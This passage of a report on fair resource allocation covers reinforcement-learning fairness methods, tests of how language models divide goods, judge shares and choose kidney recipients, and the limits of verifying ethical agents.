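| Plant | 101.7 / 16.61 / 6.34 | 99.4 / 15.98 / 6.75 | 94.9 / 15.74 / 4.99 | 13.3 / 0 / 41.64 | 43.8 / 4.08 / 49.91 |
| Job | 88.4 / 16.99 / 25.14 | 88.6 / 18.13 / 13.38 | 61.7 / 13.13 / 4.59 | 94.9 / 0 / 1,683 | 80.6 / 4.90 / 242 |
| JobAlloc | 96.3 / 21.79 / 4.44 | 95.8 / 22.21 / 2.54 | 96.0 / 22.71 / 1.48 | 99.9 / 0 / 1,840 | 90.9 / 10.62 / 422 |
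| BiasedDM | 58.3 / 0.16 / 0.0007 | 63.7 / 0.12 / 0.0033 | 63.4 / 0.15 / 0.0022 | 60.0 / 0.15 / 0.0014 | 60.2 / 0.15 / 0.0015 |

For their own methods, Kumar and Yeoh chose the β that maximized 0.1 × total − 0.9 × variance. The chosen β ranged from 0.2 in the job environments to between 0.999 and 1 in BiasedDM.

The efficiency lost to near-equality varies widely. In JobAlloc, a single agent that never leaves the job earns 100, while the fair-only method earns 96.0 with almost equal shares, about 4% less. In BiasedDM, giving everything to agent 5 is worth 1.0 per step, while equal shares are worth 0.6 on average. This is a 40% loss, and better training can't reduce it.

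The curves of total utility against variance as β rises show the expected trade-off in all five environments. The joint and split methods have similar curves. The fair-only curve is sometimes lower, probably because its utility estimates come from agents that behaved differently. In Matthew, just three split models, each run at many values of β, nearly reproduced the whole curve.

Kumar and Yeoh report that their curves beat FEN and SOTO in every environment. That comparison favours their methods because FEN and SOTO were designed for agents that act without a central allocator, and the researchers had to adapt them. At the settings in the table, FEN has a higher total than any of the new methods in Job and JobAlloc, although it leaves one agent with nothing.

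Another version of SOTO, trained on alpha-fairness, scored a variance of zero in the Job environment because no agent earned anything. Judged by variance alone, this would be the fairest result in that environment.

### GIFF: adjusting agents without retraining

*A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) proposes GIFF, a method that needs no extra training. For each agent and action, GIFF uses the agent's existing estimate of the action's value to calculate how much fairer the totals would be if that agent alone gained that amount. The central program then maximises a mixture of the original value and this fairness gain, again weighted by β.

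Suppose two robots have received 10 and 2 units so far, and the next charging slot is worth 1 unit to either. If fairness is measured as the sum of the logarithms of their totals, giving the slot to the first robot adds ln(11/10), about 0.10, and giving it to the second adds ln(3/2), about 0.41. At β = 1, the second robot gets the slot.

This calculation can fail when one agent must give something up before another can have it. If the first robot already occupies the slot, staying adds 0.10 to fairness and leaving adds nothing, so it stays. GIFF corrects for this by comparing an agent's fairness gain with the average gain if others had the resource instead. For the first robot, the difference is 0.10 − 0.41 = −0.31. The method multiplies this difference by how much better the action is than the agent's worst option, here 1 unit, and by a second parameter, δ. At β = 1, the robot leaves once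 δ exceeds about 0.31.

Kumar and Yeoh tested the correction in a job environment with four agents and 100 steps. An agent that keeps the job throughout earns 100. If the agents hand it over as often as possible, they share a total of 50, because the job is vacant during every handover. If each has one long turn, they earn 24 each, or 96 in total. Without the correction, no agent gave up the job, even at β = 1. With it, GIFF came close to the 96-point solution at a δ of about 0.1 for alpha-fairness. For the generalised Gini function, the correction began to have an effect at a δ of about 0.3, and setting both β and δ high produced the 50-point solution. An equal split can therefore reduce the total by 4% or 50%, depending on the settings.

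In a second test, 1,000 simulated vehicles served morning taxi requests in Manhattan, using real trip data. Fairness for passengers meant similar chances of a ride on different routes, and fairness for drivers meant similar numbers of trips. GIFF gave a better trade-off between efficiency and fairness for both groups than an earlier method designed for ridesharing. For passengers, a variant of the earlier method with bonuses but no penalties did as well as the matching variant of GIFF. For drivers, however, raising the fairness weight in the earlier method's variant eventually made the distribution of trips less equal than with no fairness adjustment.

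The loss of efficiency in the third test is closer to what is typical in a public service. The program assigned 13,940 households that had sought help with homelessness to emergency shelter, transitional housing, rapid rehousing or prevention, using only as many places as had historically been available. A statistical model estimated each household's chance of becoming homeless again under each option. Kumar and Yeoh ran 38 versions, each designed to equalise the average risk between groups defined by one feature, such as race or family size. They measured the loss of efficiency as the increase in the total predicted risk.

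For 90% of the features, GIFF could reduce the Gini coefficient of the group averages by 60%. The paper's text doesn't give the accompanying rise in total risk, which a homelessness service would need to know. The curves show that GIFF usually reduced inequality more than the comparison method for the same rise in total risk, and failed badly less often. But Kumar and Yeoh built that comparison method themselves by adapting the ridesharing one. Each run also used only one feature, so equalising risk by race might have widened the gap between large and small families.

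The paper includes a proof that raising β never lowers the sum of the agents' separate fairness gains in a single round. The proof assumes that the value estimates are correct and everything else stays the same. Over a whole run, a higher β also changes the situations the agents reach, so the proof doesn't guarantee a fairer final result.

### Fairness over time

Unequal shares today can even out later. Suppose the two agents divide an identical set of three goods every day. If agent 1 always gets good 3, agent 2 always gets good 2, and they take turns with good 1, their utilities alternate between (80, 40) and (35, 75). Each agent averages 57.5, and average total utility is 4.2% below the maximum, compared with 8.3% if the allocator applies maximin separately each day. Taking turns has the same effect as a coin toss but doesn't leave either agent permanently behind. It only works if both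 agents are still there tomorrow and tomorrow's goods can make up for today's loss.

To equalize what agents receive over time, an allocator has to remember what each has already received. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) gives an example in which, each day, either Alice or Bob gets a cake and the other gets a doughnut. Alice values the cake at 0.2 and the doughnut at 0.5, while Bob values them at 0.3 and 0.5. An allocator that applies maximin to each day separately always gives Alice the doughnut, so after ten days she has 5 and Bob has 3. An allocator with a complete record can give Alice the doughnut on six days and Bob on four, so that each has 3.8. This lowers the total by 5%, from 8 to 7.6.

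A complete record can also seem unfair. Suppose Alice is the only participant for ten days and receives 1 unit a day. If Bob then joins, an allocator that equalises their totals will give him everything for the next ten days. *Past-discounting* reduces the weight of older allocations by multiplying each agent's remembered total by a number γ below 1 before adding the latest utility:

new memory = γ × old memory + latest utility.

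With γ = 0.9, Alice's remembered total is about 6.5 when Bob arrives, and his overtakes hers after five days instead of ten.

Past-discounting also makes learning easier. A complete record grows throughout a task, so in a long task the learning agent keeps encountering new totals. If each step adds at most 1 unit, the record can reach 10,000 after 10,000 steps, while the discounted memory never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. Keeping an average doesn't solve the problem, because later steps change it less and less, and the agent also has to track the number of steps.

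Kumar and Yeoh tested this with ten agents and two resources per step. Each agent's value for a resource changed at random, between 0.8 and 1 for two advantaged agents and between 0 and 1 for the other eight. A central program learned which two agents to serve, with a weight of 0.9 on fairness and 0.1 on total utility. The researchers trained it for a million steps, in episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps, and repeated each setting ten times. They judged the results by what the agents received, without discounting.

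A program with no memory kept serving the two advantaged agents. A program with a complete record worked well for episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than the one with no memory. Programs that discounted the past still learned fair policies at that length. A discount factor of γ = 0.9 was enough with Nash welfare, but maximin required 0.99, probably because the maximin score changes only when the worst-off agent's position does.

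The failure of the complete record reflects problems with learning more than the efficiency lost to fairness. The program with no memory earned about 1.8 units per step. The two highest values among the eight ordinary agents average about 1.67 in total. An allocator could therefore give every agent the same long-run utility by serving the two advantaged agents in about 19% of steps and the two highest-valued ordinary agents in the rest. This would earn about 1.69 units per step, only 6% less than the program with no memory.

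The experiment shows that past-discounting helps, but it doesn't rule out other solutions. Longer training might also work, since a million steps cover only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps each, and Kumar and Yeoh note that some of the failing programs seemed to be catching up at the end. They also didn't test recording how far each agent is ahead of the worst-off one. These gaps would stay small as long as the allocation was fair, and a maximin allocator could still use them to decide whom to help.

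Past-discounting also raises a moral problem, because it gives old injustices less weight. If Bob had been there all along and the allocator had wrongly refused him for ten days, his numbers would be the same as if he had just arrived, so he would get the same partial compensation. Kumar and Yeoh support discounting with psychological research in which people give less weight to distant events and forgive old wrongs more readily. That research describes how people judge, but it doesn't show that a victim's claim weakens with time. Kumar and Yeoh themselves say that a complete record is especially relevant to long-term healthcare and education funding.

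### When fairness seems to cost nothing

The price of fairness can't be negative, because it is measured against the allocation with the highest possible total. Yet in some reported experiments, fairer agents also achieve a higher total, for reasons that differ between experiments.

Where the comparison system is already as efficient as possible, any increase in equality reduces efficiency. In BiasedDM, the decision-maker loses 0.8 for every unit that goes to agent 1 instead of agent 5. In the job environment, agents who share the job equally lose a few steps to handovers.

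Fairness can seem to involve no loss of efficiency if the comparison system was wasteful. Moving from constant handovers to one long turn each raises the total from 50 to 96 without making the shares less equal. In Plant, the joint method achieves higher total utility and lower variance than SOTO, which shows that SOTO's result was inefficient but doesn't show that equality produces more units. The same applies to the extra apples that Xu and colleagues' alpha-fair agents ate. RAWL·E's gains in total well-being are also weak evidence that fairness doesn't reduce efficiency, because the baseline agents weren't trained to maximise the group's total. A better-trained comparison system could remove any of these advantages.

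A fairness rule can also raise the total benefit by keeping participants willing to cooperate. Bertsimas and colleagues describe proposals for scheduling US flights that would have greatly reduced the cost of delays, estimated at $10 billion for airlines in the year to September 2008. Most were never adopted, apparently because some airlines would have been worse off than under the existing system. Suppose an efficient schedule would save $120 million and has a 50% chance of being accepted, while a fairer one would save $110 million and has a 90% chance. The expected savings are $60 million for the efficient schedule and $99 million for the fairer one. If airlines couldn't refuse because a regulator could impose either schedule, choosing the fairer one would cost $10 million.

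## How language-model agents allocate when tested

Calculating the price of fairness assumes that the allocator follows a known formula, but a language model has no such formula unless someone supplies one. When an operator asks only for a fair allocation, the model's training and the wording of the request determine how much efficiency it gives up and for whose benefit.

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 examined how language models allocate resources. Newer models have since replaced almost all the ones they tested, so most of the percentages below are out of date. Designers will probably learn more from how the results changed with the role, the task and the wording.

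### A mayor with twelve workers

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had each of 20 language models play the mayor of a small town, assigning work to 12 members. The members were smaller language models, and the tasks were maths problems and research questions. The mayor saw each member's scores on standard tests, assigned one task at a time and could reassign a task after a failure. Members received a commission for every task they were given, even if they failed. After each assignment, the mayor saw every member's record, the group's efficiency and the Gini coefficient of the members' task counts. The benchmark has 63 sequences of 50 tasks.

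Efficiency here means successes per unit of computing cost, and the overall score is (1 − Gini) × efficiency. If k of the 12 members share all the tasks equally and the rest get none, 1 − Gini is k/12, so a value of 0.5 is as unequal as splitting all the tasks evenly among six members.

| Allocator | 1 − Gini | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
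| Hunyuan-TurboS (most efficient model) | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| Grok 4 (least efficient model) | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning (worst model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | **36.46** |
| Rule: one of the members with the best returns | 0.250 | **122.19** | 31.24 |
| Rule: one of the six members with the best returns | 0.534 | 34.25 | 17.01 |
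| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |

Random assignment scored higher than 15 of the 20 models. The rule that favours whoever has had the fewest tasks, with ties going to the member with the best returns, scored higher than all 20. The rule that pursues efficiency alone did too, although Shi and colleagues multiplied the two measures to penalise one-sided strategies. Conversational skill did not predict the ranking, since Gemini 2.5 Pro tied for first on a popular chat leaderboard but came 19th here.

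Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian orientation. The models did concentrate the work, and all 20 were more efficient than random choice. But their efficiency ranged from 35 to 69, while a simple rule that aimed only at efficiency reached 122. Grok 4 allocated work less equally and less efficiently than the fewest-tasks rule, so no sensible trade-off between equality and efficiency can explain its choices. The instructions also asked the mayor to assign work "fairly and efficiently", so the experiment doesn't show which goals the models would pursue without that instruction.

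The label also has a conceptual problem, because efficiency in this benchmark measures only what the town gets for its money, while a utilitarian sum would also have to include the members' benefit, which is the commission. If a commission is worth the same to everyone, the members' total doesn't depend on who gets a task, except that a member who fails raises it, because the next member to try also gets paid. If a commission is worth less to someone who already has many, the sum favours spreading the work.

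A more likely explanation is that many models relied too heavily on the members' test scores. The number of tasks Grok 4 assigned each member correlated at 0.88 with the member's initial profile and only 0.26 with actual returns. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 0.56 and 0.76. The profiles didn't show costs, and large models are expensive to run, so a mayor that kept choosing the best-qualified members could allocate tasks both unequally and wastefully.

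Shi and colleagues also report that models become more utilitarian when they have to keep their explanations short, but their detailed figures only partly support this. When nine models had to explain each choice in a single sentence, inequality rose for eight, but efficiency rose for five and fell for four. OpenAI's o3 allocated less equally under this instruction even though its output didn't get shorter.

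### Making an allocation and picking one

In the mayor's job, nobody could predict what a given assignment would yield. Hosseini and Khanna removed this uncertainty by giving models everyone's exact values. They took the ten division problems that Herreiner and Puppe had given to students in Bonn and asked four models for the fairest allocation, 100 times per problem. The table shows how often the answers met each standard, and an answer can meet several.

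| Standard | Students | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap between best- and worst-off | 30.7% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 6.5% | 7.9% |
| Highest minimum | 34.4% | 33.3% | 24.1% | 13.6% | 14.4% |
| Envy-free | 43.8% | 40.9% | 51.1% | 25.8% | 38.6% |
| Highest total | 12.4% | 24.3% | 17.0% | 36.2% | 16.8% |
| Pareto efficient | 45.8% | 68.7% | 54.1% | 71.0% | 39.7% |

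The models minimised inequality far less often than the students did, but this isn't always a fault. In one problem with four goods and three people, 32.6% of the students chose an allocation that gave each person a utility of 45. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. The most common answer from both GPT-4o and Claude gave utilities of 48, 60 and 52, which is better for all three people.

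On the same problem, Llama chose (48, 20, 97) in 69% of its attempts. This allocation is harder to defend because it takes 40 units from the second person to raise the total from 160 to 165.

A problem with three goods and 5 units of money is a cleaner test because it has an equal outcome that is also Pareto efficient. The allocator only has to give each person the right good and give all the money to the second person, which yields utilities of (45, 45, 45). While 55.1% of the students found this solution, GPT-4o found it in 8% of its attempts, Gemini in 2%, and Claude and Llama never found it.

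The results changed substantially when the models could pick from a menu of four or five allocations. In the four-good problem, GPT-4o and Claude now chose the equal allocation more than 80% of the time. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose equality in any of the five problems tested this way.

Hosseini and Khanna trace part of the difference to how the models build an allocation. In their explanations, the models describe handing out goods one at a time, each to someone who values it highly. This tends to produce a high total value and sometimes an envy-free result, but it produces an equal outcome only by chance. When given a menu, a model can compare complete allocations instead of searching for one.

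GPT-4o showed a different weakness on the menu for the three-good example, where the options were (45, 40), (35, 35), (45, 65), (80, 40) and (65, 25). It picked (35, 35) in more than 60% of its answers, although three of the other four options are better for both agents. It may have treated "fairest" as meaning "most equal", which is a possible reading but a poor basis for allocating useful goods.

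### Judging one's own share

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) puts models in the position of a recipient. In each question, the participant is one of four pirates who have divided ten items. In one example, the participant's bundle is worth $58 to them, slightly less than a quarter of the $241 total, and two of the other bundles are worth more to them, at $73 and $93. In some versions, the participant says whether their share is acceptable. In others, they choose whether to keep it or swap with another pirate, and keeping it counts as judging it fair.

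An earlier study had asked 150 people, mostly in the United States and Canada, ten of these questions each. Han and colleagues gave every model the same 150 sequences of questions.

| Model | Same answer as the matched person | Same answer as most people |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 67% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 63% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 61% | 68% |
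| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 56% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55% | 60% |

The newer reasoning models did no better than Phi-4, a small model. This result is less dated than the others because GPT-5.6-Terra was the most recent model in the study. No model could have scored 100% in the first column, because people who saw the same question often disagreed. The second column is noisy because its 1,500 answers cover 372 questions, or about four people per question.

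Models and people agreed most when the bundle was very small or very large, where people also agreed with each other. For bundles of intermediate size, most models were stricter than people. These models nearly always accepted an envy-free allocation. When an allocation met only a weaker standard, such as EF1 or the maximin share, people accepted it about half the time, while the most advanced models almost never did.

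Such strictness can be a disadvantage for an agent that negotiates on someone's behalf. In the three-good example, two representatives that insisted on envy-freeness would reject all eight complete allocations and could agree only by leaving at least one good unallocated.

The strictness also seems to have little to do with concern for others. Rejecting an allocation because someone else has a better bundle is consistent with wanting that bundle. In the swap questions where participants knew the other pirates' values, every model took more than 80% of its chances to make a swap that left neither side worse off, while people took fewer than half. But a substantial share of people made swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, which most models never did.

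Changing the question affected people more than some of the models. People called their share acceptable 73% of the time but kept it only 31% of the time when offered a swap. For GPT-5.6-Terra, the figures were 30% and 26%, while for DeepSeek-R1 they rose from 25% to 46%. The two questions don't measure quite the same thing, because someone can find a share acceptable and still want a better one.

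Showing the whole allocation instead of only the participant's own bundle raised Phi-4's acceptance rate from 36% to 69% but lowered GPT-5.6-Terra's from 33% to 19%, probably because the fuller description revealed bundles worth more to GPT-5.6-Terra. Models were stricter when the question used the word "fair" instead of "acceptable", and when it was about the "allocation" instead of the participant's "share".

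Han and colleagues also had a separate model classify the written reasoning of three models. When the models could see only their own bundle, they mostly checked whether it was worth a quarter of the total. When they could see every bundle and had to decide whether to swap, they mostly reasoned about their own gain, unless the allocation was envy-free. Written reasoning may not show everything that led to an answer, but the pattern suggests that a designer can change a model's standard of fairness without meaning to.

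### Choosing who gets the kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models choices in which one of two patients must go without a kidney. They compared the models' answers with those from several human surveys, including the one with eight patient profiles that Freedman and colleagues used to break ties.

All nine models agreed with people about the two profiles with the strongest claims and the two with the weakest, but differed from them on the middle of the ranking. People usually put age before drinking, while many models did the reverse. Some models decided by a single attribute. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, even when that meant choosing a heavy drinker with a history of cancer over a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank. People were more willing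 to let several disadvantages outweigh a patient's youth.

When two patients differed only in how many family members depended on them, most people favoured the one with more dependants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models matched the majority on this comparison, but not when the patients also differed in age and drinking.

The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. Across 14 pairs of patients, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority, while the models departed from their own most common answers between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time. Dickerson and colleagues argue that it is fair to compare one model with a crowd, even though a single person would also be fairly consistent, because an organisation would query the same model over and over and its answers would replace those of many different people. A minority's view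 would then have almost no effect, as with pooled survey scores.

The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it in most scenarios, but the models hardly ever did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, though much less than people did. Rewording the option, for example as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information", changed the rate for a few models but left it low. A hospital therefore can't rely on such a model to flag cases that a person should decide, even if the model's instructions allow it to.

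### Training models on people's answers

If a model's priorities differ from people's, a developer can *fine-tune* it, or train it further, on examples of human decisions. Both the kidney study and *Fair Like Us?* tried this with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original weights stay unchanged.

Dickerson and colleagues used decisions by 132 people, who each considered 40 pairs of patients. They trained four open models on each person's first 30 decisions and tested them on the last ten. The best model, Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters, correctly predicted 58% of the choices before training and 77% after. With a coin flip as a third option, it predicted 45% before and 66% after.

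These are large gains, but an ordinary decision tree trained on the same data scored 78% and 64%. Since each patient had only three attributes, the language model added little, and a small decision tree has the advantage of being readable.

Training also made the models choose the coin flip more often, at roughly the rate people did. But more than 60% of the models' coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and when the person had flipped a coin, the models did not do so more than 75% of the time.

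Han and colleagues had less success fine-tuning models on the pirate questions. Phi-4 improved on questions about whether a share was acceptable, but mainly by giving the most common human answer regardless of whether the share was fair. Gemma's accuracy on the swap questions fell by more than 40%. They had fewer examples than the kidney study and a harder problem, with ten items and up to four bundles to compare, so their result reflects the limits of the available data more than the limits of fine-tuning in general.

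### Why the results seem to conflict

Taken at face value, the four studies variously describe models as utilitarian, tolerant of inequality, inclined toward equality and stricter about fairness than people. Some of these differences may come from the choice of models, since no model was tested in all four studies. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested in three, and its results differ in the same way. As mayor, it distributed work about as unequally as if five of the 12 members had shared it all. As a pirate, it rated its own share acceptable 28% of the time, compared with 73% for people.

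An agent's role explains much of this. A mayor loses nothing by giving most of the work to a few members, but a pirate who gets a small bundle is worse off. An agent can tolerate inequality among others and still object when its own share is smaller. Hosseini and Khanna found that telling a model it was one of the recipients changed its answers to the same problem, sometimes in its own favour and sometimes against it.

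Results depend on whether a model must propose an allocation or choose one, because finding an allocation is harder than recognising it. In the four-good problem, GPT-4o almost never proposed the equal allocation, but selected it more than 80% of the time when asked to choose. A researcher who used only one of these tests would conclude that the model was either indifferent to equality or strongly in favour of it, depending on the test.

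The studies also measure fairness in different ways. The mayor's score depends on equal numbers of tasks, the division problems compare people's utilities, and the pirates judge only their own position. In the three-good example, (80, 40) and (45, 65) both give two goods to one agent and one to the other, so a measure that counted goods would rate them as equally fair. In the kidney choices, no outcome is equal, and patients can only be given an equal chance.

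Wording matters most when the request doesn't mention fairness. When Hosseini and Khanna asked only for "an allocation" or "the most desirable" one in the three-good example, all four models most often returned (80, 40), the allocation with the highest total. This is better evidence of a utilitarian default than the mayor's results, but it may reflect a moral view less than the easiest procedure, which is to give each good to whoever values it most.

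### Instructing an agent in a principle

A designer might try to solve these problems by telling the agent which principle to follow. Hosseini and Khanna tested two ways of doing this: giving the model an explicit objective, and telling it that it cared about a principle, which they call a *persona*. Each cell shows how often the model's answer to the three-good example satisfied the principle, first with the objective and then with the persona.

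| Principle | Example that satisfies it | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | (80, 40) | 88% / 96% | 100% / 100% | 99% / 97% | 99% / 99% |
| Highest minimum | (45, 65) | 71% / 41% | 87% / 59% | 40% / 15% | 31% / 6% |
| No envy | (45, 40) | 52% / 32% | 5% / 7% | 7% / 50% | 1% / 3% |
| Equal utilities | (35, 35) | 16% / 26% | 12% / 9% | 1% / 9% | 1% / 1% |

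All four models could maximise the total almost every time. For maximin, an explicit objective worked better than a persona with every model, but even the best result was 87%. The models often failed to carry out a principle they had clearly been given, so their values can't explain every failure to choose a fair allocation elsewhere. Models have since become much better at calculation, and a current one might do well on a problem with only eight complete allocations, but real problems have far more.

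Vague encouragement had weaker effects. Han and colleagues told some models that they were generous and others that they were selfish, but neither persona consistently changed how often the models accepted their share. Shi and colleagues added a sentence to the mayor's instructions. A threat of dismissal or a promise of a stronger position raised 1 − Gini by 0.08 on average, about as much as letting one more member share the work, but lowered efficiency by 6 to 7 points. Appeals to justice or to the team's shared values raised 1 − Gini by only 0.02 or 0.03.

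Shi and colleagues infer that concrete consequences influence models more than moral arguments do. But the threat and the promise both began with an order, "You must be fair", which the moral arguments lacked. The experiment didn't test the order alone, which might have had the same effect.

When the utilities are known, it is safer to have an ordinary program calculate the allocation. The operator could state the rule in full, such as "maximise the smallest utility and break ties by the total", and a program could apply it without error. If the operator wants the language model to choose, a program can first remove every option that isn't Pareto efficient. In the three-good menu, this would have left only (45, 65) and (80, 40), so GPT-4o could not have picked (35, 35).

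A designer should also check that irrelevant changes to the prompt don't affect the result, because repeating a single version can make an agent's judgement look more stable than it is. Asking for the answer in a fixed format from the start, instead of converting it afterwards, changed GPT-4o's most common allocation in three of the ten problems and Claude's in seven. With the fixed format, Gemini gave the same allocation in 99 of 100 attempts at a six-good problem. After the researchers shuffled the order of the goods, it gave that allocation seven times.

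### From tests to deployed systems

None of these experiments observed an allocation system in actual use. An organisation that deploys an agent would normally give it detailed instructions, let it use other software and have staff review at least some decisions. Each of these could prevent the errors found in the tests or introduce new ones. The kidney study also left out medical compatibility, logistics and the law, which a hospital would have to consider.

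The four studies also did not test how well language models turn applicants' plain-language descriptions of their needs into numbers or categories, a job organisations might want them to do. The researchers supplied the numbers or attributes themselves. A model could apply maximin perfectly and still treat people unfairly if it underestimated the needs of those who write less fluently.

Agreement with people is also an uncertain standard. The comparison groups were students at one German university and survey participants from a narrow range of societies, and their answers had no consequences for anyone. Some answers were hard to justify, such as choosing (45, 45, 45) when (48, 60, 52) was available.

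Tests of one model at a time also cannot show what happens when many organisations use the same model. Human decision-makers disagree, so a person turned down by one charity may get help from another. Han and colleagues warn that systems that share one strict rule could refuse the same allocations everywhere. Whether this happens depends on how much the organisations' instructions and data differ, and researchers would have to compare the organisations' decisions to find out.

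## What can be verified about an ethical allocation

Tests like those of the language models show what an agent did in the cases researchers tried. Verification aims to show that a system meets a *specification*, a precise statement of the property it must have. People may call an allocation system "verified" in any of four senses, and a system can pass the check for one and fail the others. They may mean that one allocation satisfies a rule, that the agent follows the rule in every situation it could meet, that the rule still holds when agents pursue their own interests, or that the rule captures what people wanted.

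### Checking one allocation

Envy-freeness is easy to check from the reported values. A program compares each agent's bundle with every other agent's, using the first agent's own values. For 1,000 agents, this takes 999,000 comparisons, which is little work for a computer. Proportionality and EF1 are also easy to check. If utilities are additive, a program can confirm that an allocation has the highest total utility by checking that each good went to an agent that values it most.

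Pareto efficiency is harder to check because the program has to rule out every allocation that would be better for someone and worse for nobody. The number of ways to divide goods between two agents grows from eight with three goods to more than a billion with 30.

Suppose agent 2 holds a machine that it values at 50 and agent 1 values at 50.5. Agent 1 holds 30 smaller goods, each with a whole-number value that both agents agree on. Agent 1 would give up goods worth at most 50.5 for the machine, and agent 2 would accept no less than 50, so the allocation is inefficient exactly when some of the smaller goods add up to 50. Deciding whether such goods exist is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. A fast method exists when the numbers are small, but no known method is fast on every instance.

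Bart de Keijzer and colleagues proved in 2009 that checking whether an allocation is Pareto efficient is coNP-complete for indivisible goods with additive utilities. They also proved that deciding whether an efficient and envy-free allocation exists is even harder.

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is this allocation envy-free, EF1 or proportional? | Easy |
| Does this allocation have the highest total? | Easy |
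| Is this allocation Pareto efficient? | coNP-complete |
| Does a complete envy-free allocation exist? | NP-complete |
| Does an efficient and envy-free allocation exist? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, a class believed to be harder than both NP and coNP |

Proving that an allocation is inefficient takes only one better allocation, such as (80, 40) in place of (55, 35). Proving efficiency is sometimes just as simple, because an allocation with the highest weighted sum for some positive weights must be efficient, and anyone can check the weights good by good. For example, (80, 40) is efficient because it has the highest sum under equal weights. But no weights give (45, 65) the highest weighted sum, so an auditor has to compare it with the alternatives.

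All these checks rely on reported values, which may be false. They also can't show how the allocator reached its decision. An auditor who sees only (45, 65) can't tell whether the allocator maximised the smallest utility, tossed a coin or took a bribe. To check a rule about the allocator's conduct, the auditor has to examine the allocator itself.

### ETHAN: checking every choice in a model

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes ETHAN, an agent designed to make ethical choices that others can verify. ETHAN handles exceptional circumstances, on the assumption that developers have already tested or verified the system's normal behaviour. A separate planner proposes plans and labels each with the ethical principles it would violate. The agent ranks the plans using an *ethical policy*, which orders the principles by how serious it is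 to violate them. It prefers plans with fewer and less serious violations.

The main example, which Dennis and Fisher (2024) set out in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, is an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Its policy treats harming people as the worst violation, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging other property. The planner can offer four plans:

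| Landing site | Principle violated |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
| Empty public road | Do not damage property |
| Field with overhead power lines | Do not damage property |
| Field with people in it | Do not harm people |

The researchers used *model checking*, an automatic search through all behaviours of a formal model for a breach of a specification. They ran the agent with every combination of these plans and confirmed, for example, that it landed on the road only when the empty field was unavailable. In general, they proved that if the agent chose a plan that violated a principle, every other available plan was worse. (Strictly, no other plan was better, since the road and the field with power lines violate the same principle.)

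The proof therefore covers the agent's choice from a given list of landing sites with given labels. It doesn't show that the planner found every site, that it labelled the sites correctly or that the policy puts the principles in the right order.

The same technique would work for a small allocation problem. The eight complete allocations of the three goods form 255 possible menus, and a model checker could confirm that an allocator never picks an allocation that breaks a floor of 40 when the menu includes one that respects it. But this would cover only one set of values. If two agents can each value three goods at any whole number from 0 to 100, there are about a trillion combinations of values. A mathematical argument can cover them all at once. For example, the argument that turn-taking satisfies EF1 works for any additive values, as long as each agent picks its favourite remaining good.

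A result that seems general can also depend on the details of the model. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) starts from an experiment in which a small robot tried to stop two other robots, standing in for people, from falling into a hole. It saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The paper rebuilds the experiment as a simulation on a 5-by-5 grid because model checking needed a finite number of states.

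The researchers couldn't prove that nobody would fall into the hole, because it sometimes lay between the robot and a person. They did prove that if the robot believed a person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, it never came to believe that this person had fallen in. This held for both people, although the researchers had expected it to fail when both walked toward the hole at once and the robot could save only one. In the model, the hole always blocked the path to the second person in these cases, because the robot always moved to the same corner first. If the robot had chosen at random between equally good first moves, the result would have been different.

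### Why no checker works for every agent

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, proves that no program can correctly determine for every agent whether it will follow a given set of rules. The rules divide all possible histories of observations and actions into good and bad. The theorem assumes that at least one history is bad and that an agent that has behaved well so far always has a good action available.

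Jilk derives this from Rice's theorem, which rules out a general test for any non-trivial property of what programs compute. For example, suppose that each day an allocator runs another program, Q, from the beginning, for one step on the first day, two on the second and so on. If Q hasn't finished by then, the allocator follows the rule. If Q has finished, the allocator breaks the rule by giving everything to agent 1. The allocator will therefore break the rule if and only if Q eventually finishes. A checker that worked for every allocator could be used to tell whether any program will finish, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do.

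The theorem is correct that no single automatic method can verify every agent, but it still allows a proof that a particular agent complies. Jilk gives the example of an agent that never acts, which is easy to prove compliant. For a more useful agent, the developer may need a long proof and has to redo it whenever the code changes.

The theorem does not apply to finite models. The allocator that runs Q needs unlimited memory to keep counting days and steps. A system with finitely many states must eventually repeat one, so a checker can explore every reachable state and then stop.

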